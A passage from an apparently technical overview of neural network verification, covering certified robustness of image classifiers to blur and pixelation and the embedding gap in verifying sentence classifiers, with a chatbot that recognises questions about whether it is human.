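
for the program, where A depends on the surrogate but not on the classifier. With A = 2 and ε = 0.05, a radius of 5 shrinks to 4.5. If Aε reaches 1, no guarantee remains. The difficulty is the word "always". Measuring the surrogate's error on test images gives an estimate of ε, while the theorem needs a limit that holds for every relevant image and parameter.

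With this correction, the method certified 25.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 images for defocus blur and 45.3 per cent for pixelation. When the researchers searched for the worst blur or pixelation, the classifier was still right on 25.5 and 49.2 per cent, so the certificates leave little room for improvement. The blur in these tests is produced by a program, and a real lens may blur images differently.

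A deterministic verifier could make a similar allowance by surrounding each generated image with a ball of pixel noise as large as the generator's error. For Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 generator, covering even the average error would require a radius of about 3.9. The classifier would then have to tolerate any change up to that size, including fifteen colour values switching from minimum to maximum.

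### Verified regions of text with few sentences in them

The mismatch is worse for text, because sentences are discrete. A network that classifies sentences usually receives an embedding, a vector that another network computes from the sentence. A verifier can prove that every vector in a region gets the same answer, but most vectors do not correspond to any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap. Their main example is a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human, as proposed laws would require.

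They measure verifiability, the percentage of regions that the verifier proves, and generalisability, the percentage of new sentences with a similar meaning whose vectors fall inside the regions. When the regions are small balls around known sentences, shrinking them makes them easier to prove but leaves fewer new sentences inside. In the extreme case, a developer can report 100 per cent verifiability for regions that contain no new sentences.

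Casadio and colleagues build better regions from variations of a sentence. For example, a program changes words in "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" to make six other versions. The region is the smallest box around the vectors of all seven sentences, rotated to fit them more closely. These boxes were easier to verify than balls and more likely to contain new sentences, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. The convex hull of the vectors would fit even more closely, but computing it is infeasible in so many dimensions.

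The generalisability score depends on the program that generates the new sentences. If real users phrase the question in ways the program never generates, the regions may not contain those phrasings, and the score won't reflect this.

A region can also contain a sentence with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which does not ask whether the chatbot is human. If its vector lies in the verified region, the proof guarantees that the network misclassifies it. With images, a person can often find such mistakes by decoding points from the region and looking at them. An arbitrary sentence vector can't be decoded this way because the embedding function has no inverse, so Casadio and colleagues test known sentences and report how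 often those with the wrong meaning fall inside the region.
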